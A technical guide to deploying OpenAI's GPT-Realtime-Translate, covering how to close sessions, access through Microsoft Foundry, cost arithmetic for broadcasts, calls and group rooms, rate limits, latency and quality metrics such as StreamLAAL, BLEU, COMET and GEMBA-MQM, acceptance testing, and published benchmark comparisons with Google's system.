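### Closing without losing the last sentence

The translation is still a few seconds behind when the speaker finishes, so closing the connection then discards whatever hasn't arrived yet. In the earlier example, the German caller's sentence ends with *nicht bekommen habe*, so the missing part could be that the bill never came.

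Over a WebSocket, the application should stop sending audio and send `session.close`. OpenAI then processes the remaining input, sends the rest of the speech and text, and finishes with `session.closed`. During this time the receiving task has to keep running. The sending task can end the session like this:

```python
await ws.send(json.dumps({"type": "session.close"}))
try:
    await asyncio.wait_for(session_closed.wait(), timeout=15)
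except asyncio.TimeoutError:
    log.warning("The end of the translation may be missing")
await ws.close()
```

The 15-second limit comes from OpenAI's current sample code, and developers can adjust it. The June 2026 version had no limit, so an application built from it could wait forever if `session.closed` never came. If the connection ends without that message, the application should mark the transcript as incomplete. A later section covers how to recover from a dropped connection.

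`session.closed` means that OpenAI has sent everything, but the last few seconds of audio may still be in the application's playback queue. The application should let the queue run out before it hangs up the phone call or stops the audio player.

OpenAI describes this procedure only for WebSocket connections. With WebRTC, a cautious approach is to mute the microphone, wait until the translated speech has stopped for a few seconds, and then close the connection.

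A session can also expire during a long event. The `session.created` message includes an expiry time, `expires_at`, which the application should compare with the planned length of the event.

### Access through Microsoft Foundry

Companies that already buy their computing from Microsoft can use the model through Microsoft Foundry, its platform for AI models. The first thing to check is whether their account offers it. A customer commenting on Microsoft's *A New Chapter for Realtime AI*, the launch post from May 2026, complained that the new models weren't available in their subscription. The command they used to check is also useful for others:

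```sh
az cognitiveservices account list-models --resource-group GROUP \
  --name RESOURCE -o json | grep gpt-realtime-translate
```

If the model appears, the developer creates a deployment, which is a named copy of the model in the company's account. The deployment's name replaces the model's name in the address, so an application that sends `gpt-realtime-translate` will fail if the deployment is named `translate-test`. Microsoft accepts an API key for signing in but recommends Entra ID, its identity service, for finished products.

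The right address is less clear. Microsoft says the model connects in the same way as its other realtime models, and those use `/openai/v1/realtime`. But OpenAI has a separate address for translation, and Microsoft also says that its Realtime API follows OpenAI's specification. Combining the two gives this address, which Microsoft's instructions don't mention:

```text
wss://RESOURCE.openai.azure.com/openai/v1/realtime/translations?model=DEPLOYMENT
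```

Another customer's experience suggests trying this one first. In *Azure OpenAI Realtime API + gpt-realtime-whisper*, Autin (2026) describes trying to connect to OpenAI's specialised transcription model at the ordinary `/openai/v1/realtime` address. Microsoft's server returned an HTTP 400 error stating that the operation doesn't work with that model. GPT-Realtime-Translate is also specialised, so it may behave the same way. A ten-minute connection test would settle this before a company plans a project around Foundry.

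The only difference from OpenAI's specification that Microsoft states is that the `transcription` setting, which turns on the source transcript, also needs the name of a deployment. A company that wants source captions therefore has to deploy a transcription model alongside the translator. In June, Morgan (2026) reported that Microsoft's server returned an HTTP 500 error when he requested a client secret for a voice-agent session with transcription turned on. The same request worked without transcription. If this also happens with translation, the developer can try leaving the setting out of the request and turning it on with `session.update` once the session is open.

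Foundry also gives companies limited control over where Microsoft processes the audio. In June 2026 Microsoft listed the model in six regions: Canada Central, Central US, East US 2, France Central, Sweden Central and South India. But it offered the model only as a "Global Standard" deployment, so it may process the audio in any region where it has deployed the model. Stored data stays in the chosen part of the world, but a French hospital that selects France Central can't assume that its patients' speech stays in France, or even in the European Union, during translation. Microsoft sells deployments of some other models that keep processing within the EU or a single region, but its June list had neither option for GPT-Realtime-Translate.

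## Arranging sessions and estimating cost for broadcasts, calls and group meetings

Each translation session costs $0.034 per minute of audio, or $2.04 an hour. OpenAI set that price at launch, and Fora Soft's *OpenAI Realtime API pricing*, a software company's guide, still listed it in November 2026. OpenAI's *API Pricing* also quotes $0.00057 per second, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't round a 20-second call up to a full minute. A session has only one target language, so most of the work in an estimate is counting sessions:

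cost = sessions × minutes × $0.034

### One speaker and an audience

A broadcast needs one session for each target language, all receiving the same audio. An English talk with Spanish, French and Japanese listeners needs three sessions, so an hour costs 3 × $2.04 = $6.12. English-speaking listeners hear the original. Translating the talk into all 12 of the model's target languages other than English would cost $24.48 an hour.

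Audience size doesn't affect these figures if a server runs the sessions. For production broadcasts, OpenAI recommends a media worker, a server program that sends the event's audio to the sessions and publishes the translated tracks or captions to everyone. A simpler version runs in the listener's browser, where a page captures another tab's audio with `getDisplayMedia()` and sends it over WebRTC. This is fine for a prototype, but every listener has a separate session, so with 500 listeners the hour would cost $1,020 instead of $6.12.

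In its launch announcement, OpenAI illustrates this arrangement with a demonstration clip involving Vimeo, the video hosting company. The model translates a product education video while it plays, so customers abroad don't have to wait for a separately produced version. OpenAI gives no error rates or viewer numbers, and doesn't say that Vimeo had added the feature to its service.

Translating a recording every time somebody plays it is also wasteful. A ten-minute video costs $0.34 per play in each language, so 1,000 plays cost $340. Translating it once and saving the track costs $0.34 in total and lets somebody check the translation before customers hear it.

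### A call between two people

A call needs one session per direction. If both stay open throughout a 30-minute call, they process 60 minutes of audio and cost $2.04. A support centre that handles 1,000 six-minute calls a day would pay $408 a day (1,000 calls × 6 minutes × 2 sessions × $0.034 a minute).

The call with the Polish customer from the earlier example costs slightly more because GPT-Live-1 has to produce the Polish replies, which GPT-Realtime-Translate can't do. Fora Soft lists GPT-Live-1 at $0.05 per minute, with any backend model charged separately. A 30-minute call costs $1.02 for GPT-Realtime-Translate and $1.50 for GPT-Live-1, or $2.52 in total before backend charges.

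Hold time is billed too, so sending ten minutes of hold music through both sessions costs $0.68. The model may also try to translate the lyrics. For a long hold, it makes sense to close the sessions and open new ones when the agent returns.

Deutsche Telekom's support calls are the best-known example of this arrangement, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works there. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that Deutsche Telekom was "testing the model for multilingual voice interactions", but published no results. Two months later, OpenAI's *How Deutsche Telekom is rewiring telecommunications with AI* (2026) still described the company as exploring real-time translation with several models, and didn't name GPT-Realtime-Translate.

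Deutsche Telekom also has a call assistant that translates inside the phone network, but it is separate from this test. De Looper (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom’s OpenAI partnership has scaled from pilot to full production*, reports that the company unveiled the assistant with a different supplier, ElevenLabs. The article also reports that AI resolves about half of the issues it handles without a human stepping in, but that figure measures automated customer service, not the quality of GPT-Realtime-Translate.

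### Why each speaker needs a separate track

OpenAI advises against mixing both sides of a call into one stream to save a session, because a mixed stream makes it harder to identify speakers, caption them and handle overlapping speech.

If a customer says "Tuesday" in German just as the agent says "Thursday" in English, a mixed recording combines both words in one waveform, from which the model has to produce one translation. Even a correct translation wouldn't show who proposed which day, because the transcript has no speaker labels. Phone systems that record the two parties on separate stereo channels should therefore split the channels before converting to mono.

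Tracks can also mix by accident. If the customer uses a speakerphone, the microphone may pick up the German translation of the agent's answer. The customer's session then translates it back into English, and the agent hears a version of their own words a few seconds later. Headsets prevent this, and echo cancellation helps. In a video room, the media worker must also ignore the translated tracks it has published, or it will translate them again.

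### A group room

For a room with several speakers, OpenAI gives this rule of thumb:

sessions ≈ active speaker tracks × distinct target languages

Take a meeting with two English speakers, one Spanish speaker and one Japanese speaker. Four speakers times three languages gives 12 sessions, or $24.48 an hour. But this count includes translating each person into the language they already speak. Leaving those sessions out gives 8:

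| Speaker | Languages to translate into | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| First English speaker | Spanish, Japanese | 2 |
| Second English speaker | Spanish, Japanese | 2 |
| Spanish speaker | English, Japanese | 2 |
| Japanese speaker | English, Spanish | 2 |

The meeting then costs 8 × $2.04 = $16.32 an hour. When every speaker's language is also a target language, the number of sessions is speakers × (languages − 1), here 4 × 2 = 8.

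A team can leave out the four sessions with little loss. The Spanish-to-Spanish and Japanese-to-Japanese sessions would have no listener. The two English-to-English sessions would be useful only if one English speaker switched to another language and the other didn't understand it. A team whose members often switch languages may want to keep them.

Participants who don't speak add sessions only if they need a language the meeting isn't already using. A listener who needs Korean, for example, requires a Korean session for each of the four speakers, which adds $8.16 an hour to the cost. If that person starts speaking, the application needs three more sessions, for a total of 15.

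These counts assume that a media worker makes each translation once and shares it. For small rooms, OpenAI suggests that each listener's browser can instead open sessions for the remote speakers that person wants translated. This avoids the need for a media worker but duplicates some translations. In the example, each English speaker needs two sessions and the other two people need three each, for a total of 10, or $20.40 an hour. The difference grows with the audience. Twenty more English listeners would add 40 browser sessions, or $81.60 an hour, but no sessions if a media worker shared the translations.

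A formal meeting can be cheaper still if a chair lets only one person speak at a time, because the application can send the current speaker's audio to one session per language. The example would then need three sessions and cost $6.12 an hour. The application would have to play the original audio when the speaker and listener share a language, because OpenAI doesn't say what the model does with speech already in the target language. This arrangement also fails when people interrupt each other, so it suits a panel or a hearing better than a team meeting.

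### Paying for silence

If one person speaks at a time, only two of the eight sessions in the group example carry speech at any moment. Of the $16.32 hourly cost, $4.08 therefore pays for speech and $12.24 for silence.

Developers should assume that silence in a translation session costs money, although OpenAI doesn't explicitly say so. OpenAI bills these sessions by audio duration, and the silence it asks applications to send is audio too. Developers can check by sending ten minutes of silence from an otherwise unused project and seeing whether $0.34 appears on the bill.

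The older method of prompting gpt-realtime-2.1 to interpret works differently. OpenAI explains that voice detection filters out empty audio in voice-agent sessions, so it normally doesn't count as input. The user's speech uses one token per 100 milliseconds and the model's speech one per 50 milliseconds. At the prices Fora Soft lists, $32 per million audio input tokens and $64 per million output tokens, a minute of speech and an equally long translation cost:

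- Input: 600 tokens × $32 / 1,000,000 = $0.0192
- Output: 1,200 tokens × $64 / 1,000,000 = $0.0768
- Total: $0.096

This is nearly three times the price of a minute of GPT-Realtime-Translate, but it applies only to minutes when somebody speaks. GPT-Realtime-Translate is cheaper if the speaker talks for more than about 35% of the session (0.034 / 0.096), so it is much cheaper for a lecture. In the four-person room, where each person speaks for about a quarter of the time, the older method would cost about $11.52 an hour instead of $16.32.

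That comparison slightly understates the cost of the older method because it leaves out text tokens and the conversation history, which the API sends to the model again for every response. Caching makes repeated history much cheaper, and developers can set a low limit on how much the model receives, since interpreting often doesn't require most of it. But listeners still have to wait for each turn to end, and few people in a meeting would accept that delay to save $5 an hour.

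Closing the sessions of people who have been muted for a long time is a better way to save money. Muting alone doesn't help, because a muted WebRTC track still sends silence. The application has to reopen a person's sessions before they speak again, perhaps when they raise a hand, or it will miss their first words.

### Adding source captions

The session price includes the translated speech and its text, but a transcript in the speaker's language costs extra. OpenAI states that the Realtime API bills input transcription separately, although its detailed explanation covers voice-agent sessions. OpenAI's *GPT-Realtime-Whisper* lists the transcription model used in OpenAI's translation example at $0.017 per minute. A session with both translation and transcription therefore costs $0.051 per minute, or $3.06 an hour.

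Every session for the same speaker receives the same audio, so only one of them needs to produce the source transcript. For the talk in three languages, this brings the hourly cost to $6.12 + $1.02 = $7.14. Turning transcription on in all three sessions would raise the total to $9.18 and produce the same captions three times. In the group room, transcribing each speaker once adds $4.08 an hour, compared with $8.16 for transcribing in all eight sessions.

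A support centre may not need the source transcript. Microsoft points out that the translated transcript already gives agents a written record of the call in their own language.

### How many events can run at once

The table shows how many events of each kind fit within OpenAI's rate limits if nothing else is running:

| Tier | Sessions | Talks in three languages | Two-way calls | Four-person rooms (8 sessions) |
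|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 16 | 25 | 6 |
| 2 | 200 | 66 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 400 | 133 | 200 | 50 |
| 4 | 650 | 216 | 325 | 81 |
| 5 | 850 | 283 | 425 | 106 |

The tier needed depends on how many calls overlap in the busiest minute, not on the daily total. The support centre with 1,000 six-minute calls a day would average only 12.5 simultaneous calls if they were spread evenly over eight hours. Tier 1 could handle that, but not 40 customers calling at once because of a network fault.

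OpenAI raises an account's tier automatically as it sends more requests and spends more, so an organiser with a new account should check its tier well before a large event. The limits also roughly cap hourly spending on translation, including what strangers could spend through an unprotected `/session` address. The cap is $102 an hour at Tier 1, with 50 sessions running continuously, and $1,734 at Tier 5.

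### Events longer than one session

*Realtime conversations*, OpenAI's guide to voice-agent sessions, gives a maximum session length of 60 minutes. OpenAI doesn't publish a separate figure for translation. The limit used to be 30 minutes, according to developer notes quoted in a forum reply in *Realtime API Session Timeout (Post GA)*. Planning for 60 minutes is sensible unless the session's `expires_at` time is earlier.

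Microsoft's session limit may be shorter than OpenAI's. Laurence C (2026) reported in *GPT Realtime maximum session length 30 minutes* that Azure's European service disconnected a voice agent's callers after 30 minutes, while calls through OpenAI in the US could last 60 minutes.

A longer event needs a series of sessions, and a scheduled break is the easiest time to change over. Without a break, a server using WebSockets can change sessions between sentences:

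1. About five minutes before the session expires, open another with the same settings. Wait for `session.updated`, then send it silence.
2. When the speaker next pauses, start sending the speech to the new session, and send `session.close` to the old one.
3. Play the rest of the old session's translation. Keep any speech from the new session in a queue until `session.closed` arrives and the old audio has finished playing.
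4. Add the time of the changeover to the new session's caption times, which probably start again from zero.

If the speaker doesn't pause, the application should still switch about a minute before the deadline, because splitting a sentence is better than losing the translation.

Changing sessions adds little to the cost. A three-hour talk in three languages costs $18.36, and three changeovers, with up to five minutes of overlap in each language, add at most $1.53 (3 × 3 × 5 × $0.034). But overlapping sessions also count toward the rate limit. An account running 50 sessions at Tier 1 can't open replacements, and one running 30 can't replace them all at once. Starting the sessions a few minutes apart spreads out the changeovers.

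The new session also starts without the earlier audio as context. It may translate a recurring term differently, or the voice may change, so a rehearsal should include at least one changeover.

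## Testing delay and translation quality before launch

OpenAI advises developers to test with real audio and bilingual reviewers, and to track delay separately from translation quality. Waiting longer before translating improves quality but increases delay, so a combined score would hide the tradeoff.

### Timing what the listener hears

The easiest way to time a session is to record it in stereo, with the speaker on the left channel and the listener's headphones on the right. Both channels share one clock, so the recording captures the delay from the network, the model and the playback queue. A server log can miss the queue delay because it shows when each piece of audio arrived, and the listener may hear that piece several seconds later if others are ahead of it.

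OpenAI tells developers to test two delays but doesn't define them. The delay to first translated audio is best measured from the speaker's first word to the first audible word of translation, because the output may begin with silence. The delay at the end of an utterance runs from the speaker's last word to the end of the last translated word. On a support call, the agent has to wait this long before answering.

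A translation can have a short delay to first audio and still fall further behind as the speaker continues. Suppose it starts after two seconds but takes 10% longer to say than the original. A ten-minute talk then produces eleven minutes of translation, which ends 62 seconds after the speaker does. In *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026) found this growing lag in other systems. On ten-minute English talks translated into Japanese, where the translated sentences were up to about three seconds longer than the originals, the lag passed 200 seconds.

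Measuring the ear-voice span throughout the session exposes the problem. VoiceFrom's *What your audience actually waits for* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells live translation, describes how to automate the measurement:

1. Transcribe both channels and use forced alignment, which matches a transcript to its audio, to find when each word starts and ends.
2. Ask a language model to pair each source phrase with its translation. The translated phrases may come in a different order, and omitted phrases stay unpaired.
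3. For each pair, subtract the start time of the source phrase from the start time of the translated phrase.
4. Report the median and the 90th percentile, which is the delay that the slowest 10% of phrases exceed.

Unpaired phrases have no delay to measure, so a system that skips difficult sentences can look fast. The developer should count unpaired phrases separately as omissions. It also helps to check about 50 of the pairs by hand. VoiceFrom cites research in which automated measurements came within 0.1 seconds of human ones at the median, but that research used conventional word-matching software rather than a language model.

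The same method works for captions if the developer uses the time when each phrase appears on screen.

The 90th percentile delay matters because averages hide long waits. *Going Beyond Your Expectations in Latency Metrics for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Iranzo-Sánchez et al., 2025) compared two systems entered in a competition, each with a mean delay of about 2.4 seconds. The slowest 1% of segments were delayed by at least 4.8 seconds with one system and 7.5 with the other, and the longest delays were 10.4 and 31.3 seconds, respectively. In a live talk, one 31-second delay can delay everything after it.

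### LAAL and StreamLAAL

Research papers usually report delay in a different way, which a developer needs to understand to compare a test with published results. Length-Adaptive Average Lagging, or LAAL, measures how far a system falls behind an ideal translator who starts immediately and spaces the words evenly over the sentence:

LAAL = (1/τ) × Σ (dᵢ − dᵢ*), summed from i = 1 to τ

dᵢ* = (i − 1) × T / max(N, R)

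- i is the position of a word in the system's translation.
- dᵢ is the number of seconds of source audio the system had received when it output word i.
- dᵢ* is the time at which the ideal translator would have output that word.
- T is the length of the source sentence in seconds.
- N is the number of words in the system's translation, and R is the number in a human reference translation.
- τ is the position of the first word that the system output after receiving the whole source sentence. LAAL ignores any words after that one.

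In this example, a spoken sentence lasts six seconds, and the system's translation and the reference translation each have six words. The system outputs its six words after receiving 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 6 seconds of audio. The ideal translator outputs one word per second (6 / 6), starting at zero seconds.

| Word | Audio received, dᵢ | Ideal time, dᵢ* | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 s | 0 s | 3 s |
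| 2 | 4 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| 3 | 5 s | 2 s | 3 s |
| 4 | 6 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| 5 | 6 s | 4 s | Ignored |
| 6 | 6 s | 5 s | Ignored |

The fourth word is the first to come out after all the audio has arrived, so τ = 4 and LAAL is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 3.0 seconds. Including words 5 and 6, with lags of 2 and 1 seconds, would lower the average to 2.5. Their lags are shorter only because dᵢ can't rise above 6 once the sentence has ended.

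The max(N, R) in the formula stops a system from improving its score by producing extra words. An older measure, Average Lagging, divided T by the length of the reference alone. *Over-Generation Cannot Be Rewarded* (Papi, Gaido and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that began a Spanish translation with "En primer lugar" where the reference had "Primero". The two extra words shifted every later word relative to the ideal schedule. Average Lagging gave a delay of 0.20 seconds and LAAL gave 0.71, while matching the words by hand gave 0.85.

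LAAL needs separate sentences, but a live stream has no such boundaries. Papi, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *StreamAtt*, therefore introduced StreamLAAL. It splits the continuous translation into pieces that match the reference sentences, calculates LAAL for each piece and takes the average:

StreamLAAL = (LAAL₁ + LAAL₂ + … + LAALₛ) / S

S is the number of sentences in the recording, and time for each sentence is measured from when the speaker begins it. If the software that splits the translation puts a few words in the wrong sentence, their delays will be wrong.

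*Better Late Than Never* (Polák, Papi and colleagues, 2025) tested how often delay measures correctly identify the faster of two systems, judged by the average time between each source word and its translation. StreamLAAL was right for 82% of 594 pairs, but for translation into Japanese it was right only 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The paper's own measure, LongYAAL, was right 94% of the time overall. It uses better matching software and counts words that come out after their sentence has ended, as they often do in live translation.

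Even when two systems differed by one second, StreamLAAL ranked them correctly only 90% of the time. LongYAAL reached the same accuracy at a difference of about 0.26 seconds. A half-second advantage on StreamLAAL is therefore a poor reason to choose one service over another.

Both measures were designed for text, so for speech, Xue and colleagues transcribe the translated audio and use the time each word finishes playing. A developer should check whether a published figure includes computing time, since standard StreamLAAL counts only the audio received. The ear-voice span is more useful for a launch decision because it is the delay people will hear.

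### Scoring the translation

The German caller from the first section might say *Ich habe die Rechnung vom Mai nicht bekommen*. Suppose the human reference is "I did not receive the bill for May", and two systems produce these translations:

- A: "I did receive the bill for May"
- B: "The May invoice never reached me"

A has the meaning backwards and B is correct. BLEU, the most widely used automatic score, nevertheless ranks A far above B. It measures how many of a translation's word sequences also appear in the reference:

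BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that match, and so on. B, a penalty for short translations, is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the translation.

For A, the four shares are 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 2/4, and the penalty is e^(1 − 8/7) = 0.87, so BLEU is about 61. B has no two-word sequence in common with the reference, so it scores 0. In practice, researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which makes such extreme scores less likely. BLEU is easy to compute and repeatable, and a sudden drop is good evidence that something has broken. But a good paraphrase can score low, and a missing "not" may barely lower the score.

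chrF compares sequences of characters, usually up to six at a time. If P is the average share of the translation's sequences found in the reference, and R the share of the reference's sequences found in the translation, the usual version is:

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

chrF gives partial credit when a translation uses the right word with a different ending. It is also useful for Japanese and Chinese, where BLEU scores depend on how the software divides the text into words. But chrF would still score A above B.

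COMET is a neural model that predicts how people would rate a translation, instead of counting matches. It takes the source, the translation and usually a reference, though a version called CometKiwi needs no reference. MetricX, from Google, also predicts human ratings but gives an error score from 0 to 25, so lower is better. Gradium, a competitor of OpenAI in live translation, plots 25 minus MetricX in its charts, so higher is better there. Both COMET and MetricX can rate B as a good translation even though its wording differs from the reference. However, the developer can't tell from a single score what went wrong, and one changed digit in a long sentence may hardly affect it.

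For written translation, these models are clearly better than counting matches. In a yearly comparison of metrics reported in *GEMBA-MQM* (Kocmi and Federmann, 2023), COMET ranked 93.5% of system pairs in the same order as human experts and MetricX 93.4%, against 85.9% for BLEU and 85.2% for chrF.

COMET may be less reliable for live interpreting. In *EviSI* (2026), Yan, Li and colleagues had professional interpreters rate six commercial speech translation systems. For English to Chinese, COMET matched the interpreters' ranking on 9 of the 15 pairs of systems, and BLEU matched it on 12. With only six systems, a few close calls could explain the gap, but COMET may also be poorly suited to the way interpreters work. They shorten repetitive speech and keep close to the speaker's word order. In *Simul-COMET*, Doi, Makinae and colleagues found that COMET tends to score translations higher when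 they reorder the sentence, because it was trained on translations made without time pressure.

Automatic scores also seem less reliable for informal speech. When *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) compared a COMET model with a language-model judge, the two disagreed on 21 to 50% of conversational and social-media texts, but only about 10% of more formal ones. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026), an accurate Korean translation had a high CometKiwi score but failed 21 of 23 yes-or-no checks, mainly because it sounded cold. That verdict seems harsh, and a language model wrote the checks, but a company whose agents have to calm angry customers would want to know about the tone.

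### Using a language model to find errors

GEMBA-MQM asks GPT-4 to mark each error in a translation, name its type and grade it as critical, major or minor. It needs no reference, and the same prompt with three fixed examples works for every language pair. The usual weights are 25, 5 and 1, so the penalty for a translation is:

penalty = 25 × critical + 5 × major + 1 × minor

A careful annotator would penalise A for the missing "not" and would not penalise B, which is the opposite of BLEU's ranking. In the yearly comparison, GEMBA-MQM agreed with experts on 96.5% of system pairs. Its list of errors is also easier to act on than a score, since a developer can see, for example, that half the penalties come from dates.

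The prompt defines a "critical" error as one that stops the reader from understanding the text. That definition needs changing for live translation, because a mistranslation such as "I did receive the bill" is easy to understand. A better definition is an error that could lead someone to make the wrong decision.

Numbers and dates need a separate check too. The researchers removed the error category for formats of dates, currencies, names and phone numbers because the model marking the errors misused it. For example, it had marked "Admission to the monument is 16.50 Euros" as an error, though this was a correct translation from Czech. After the change, the model moved about half of the errors it had put in that category to other categories and stopped marking the rest. Comparing each number with a prepared answer is simpler and more reliable.

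Language models also tend to rate their own output too highly, according to research cited in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026). A judge from a company other than OpenAI is therefore a sensible precaution. It also helps to record the judge's exact version, because an update to the judge could otherwise look like a change in the translations.

### Scoring speech

All these text scores require a transcript of the translated speech. The usual method is to run the audio through speech recognition and score the resulting text, as in ASR-BLEU. The recogniser can add mistakes that weren't in the audio. It can also hide unclear speech by writing the likely word when the voice mumbled it.

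GPT-Realtime-Translate returns text along with the audio, so developers can score that text and compare it with a speech recogniser's transcript of the audio. Xue and colleagues made this comparison for another company's system. Two recognisers differed from the system's Chinese text by about 5% of characters, but from its Japanese text by more than 27%. Because both recognisers had trouble with the Japanese audio, the researchers suspected that the voice was unclear. When the text and the transcript differ, somebody has to listen to the audio.

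Long recordings also have to be divided into sentences before scoring, and text scores become less reliable when software makes the divisions, according to IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*. Xue and colleagues give a missing sentence the lowest quality score but leave it out of the delay calculation. Dropped sentences can therefore improve the delay figure, which is a reason to check it alongside the quality score.

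BLASER 2.0 scores translations without a transcript by comparing numerical representations of the source and translated audio. *Speech to speech assessment vs text based assessment* found that its scores had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings of interpreting, similar to text measures. The scores therefore account for about 40% of the variation in the ratings (0.63²), so they can help find recordings worth checking but aren't enough to approve a launch.

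Bilingual reviewers can judge meaning, tone, pronunciation and voice together. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) found that even the best system scored 1.2 points below humans on a five-point scale for conveying what speakers intend. But reviewers are expensive, get tired and disagree with each other. They may also miss a wrong phone number if the rest of the sentence sounds right.

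### Running an acceptance test

The table lists everything OpenAI recommends testing, with a way to test each item.

| What to test | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Each language pair | Test both directions of a call separately |
| Names, numbers, dates, currency and phone numbers | Mark each item right or wrong against a prepared answer |
| Specialist terms | Include products launched after September 2024 |
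| Mixed languages | Use speakers who switch in the middle of a sentence |
| Accents, fast speech and overlapping speech | Set a minimum number of recordings for each |
| Delay to first audio and at the end of an utterance | Measure both on the stereo recording |
| Subtitle timing | Compare each caption with the phrase it translates |
| Voice consistency | Listen to a full-length session, including a changeover |
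| Reconnection | Cut the network during a sentence and count the lost words |

Test recordings should come from the intended use, with the speakers' permission. Read-aloud sentences are too clean, and a phone service should be tested with phone audio, sent at normal speed.

OpenAI recommends a "golden set" for services that depend on exact names or terms. This is a fixed collection of difficult items with known answers, and it should include phrases that are easy to get wrong in the language being tested. In German, for example, 54 is spoken as "four-and-fifty", so a translator that starts too soon may begin with the wrong digit. Similarly, *halb drei* means half past two, not half past three. If the real recordings contain too few such items, actors can record more.

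Two bilingual reviewers then score the translations independently. They should listen once without pausing, as a customer would, and then replay the recording to mark errors. Their scoring form could follow the one used at WMT (2026), a yearly machine translation competition, where reviewers first mark the faulty words and then give a score from 0 to 100, with the surrounding text in view. The two reviewers can probably work from the audio alone. In *NaijaS2ST* (2026), adding a transcript of the source barely changed reviewers' scores, although they had already scored the same 300 items without it and may have remembered their answers.

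The reviewers shouldn't be the people who built the product. They should record how often they disagree, then settle disagreements about critical errors together. The company should also write down its pass marks before anyone sees a result, because 95% correct can start to look good enough once the product has scored it.

This example and its results are invented. A phone company tests German-to-English translation on 60 five-minute support calls. Ten of the callers have strong regional accents, ten mix German and English, and ten often talk over the agent. Reviewers score ten sentences from each call, 600 in all. The golden set has 200 items.

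| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden-set items correct | At least 196 of 200 | 191 | Fail |
| Sentences with a critical error | At most 6 of 600 | 5 | Pass |
| Average reviewer score | At least 80 | 86 | Pass |
| Median ear-voice span | At most 4 s | 3.2 s | Pass |
| 90th percentile of ear-voice span | At most 7 s | 5.9 s | Pass |
| Rise in median span from first to last minute | At most 1 s | 0.4 s | Pass |
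| Median delay at the end of an utterance | At most 5 s | 4.1 s | Pass |

The company shouldn't launch yet, even though six of the seven results are good. Of the nine wrong items, six are names of new products, two are dates and one is an amount of money. The company could run the same set through a model that accepts a glossary, such as GPT-Live-1, to see whether that model translates the names more accurately without making more mistakes with the dates.

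Suppose four of the five critical errors came from the ten callers with strong accents. Those callers supplied 100 of the sentences, so their error rate is 4%, compared with 0.2% for everyone else. A separate pass mark for each group would have flagged the higher rate.

Finding five critical errors in 600 sentences also doesn't prove that the true rate is below 1%, because chance could plausibly produce that result even if the rate were nearly 2%. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 1%, the company would have to allow no more than one critical error in 600 sentences, or review many more sentences.

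Translating the 300 minutes of calls costs only $10.20, so the company can afford to run them several times to see how much the output varies. Most of the expense is the reviewers' time. The company should keep the recordings and repeat at least the golden set every month, in case OpenAI updates the model.

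## What published tests found

Four organisations have published test results for GPT-Realtime-Translate. Three build their own translation systems and the fourth is an OpenAI customer, so none is neutral. OpenAI's launch announcement gives no quality or delay scores from its own testing.

### English into German, Japanese and Russian

The most detailed test comes from SB Intuitions, the company that built the small Hikari model. To see how Hikari compared with commercial services, Koshkin and colleagues put GPT-Realtime-Translate and Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate through the same test. All the source speech was English, and it came from five sets of recordings:

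- **IWSLT 2025:** 21 scientific talks of about six minutes each, from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a computational linguistics conference
- **ACL:** 21 talks in the same format from the 2026 meeting
- **Bloomberg:** one business broadcast of about an hour and a half
- **Yodas:** five YouTube videos of 10 to 30 minutes each
- **MCIF:** about 34 hours of scientific talks, used as development material for the 2026 IWSLT competition

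The lag in the table is StreamLAAL, in seconds.

| Target | Test set | COMET, OpenAI | COMET, Google | BLEU, OpenAI | BLEU, Google | Lag, OpenAI | Lag, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | IWSLT 2025 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 38.2 | 43.7 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| German | ACL | 0.90 | 0.84 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| German | Bloomberg | 0.91 | 0.84 | 35.6 | 40.6 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| German | Yodas | 0.87 | 0.84 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
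| German | MCIF | 0.89 | 0.86 | 37.8 | 41.1 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Japanese | IWSLT 2025 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 31.5 | 40.4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Japanese | ACL | 0.79 | 0.73 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Japanese | Bloomberg | 0.68 | 0.64 | 21.6 | 31.4 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Japanese | Yodas | 0.75 | 0.72 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Japanese | MCIF | 0.77 | 0.71 | 29.2 | 38.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Russian | IWSLT 2025 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 34.8 | 31.5 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
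| Russian | ACL | 0.80 | 0.79 | 28.9 | 33.4 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Russian | Bloomberg | 0.86 | 0.84 | 31.5 | 41.6 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Russian | Yodas | 0.79 | 0.80 | 29.1 | 33.2 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Russian | MCIF | 0.81 | 0.78 | 32.4 | 39.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 |

OpenAI's model had the higher COMET score in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Google's had the higher BLEU score in 13 and the shorter lag in 14. The average lag was 4.9 seconds for OpenAI and 2.4 seconds for Google.

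OpenAI's lead on COMET is clearest in German (0.89 against 0.85 on average) and Japanese (0.75 against 0.70). In Russian the averages are 0.81 and 0.80. Each score comes from a single run, so the Russian result is best treated as a tie.

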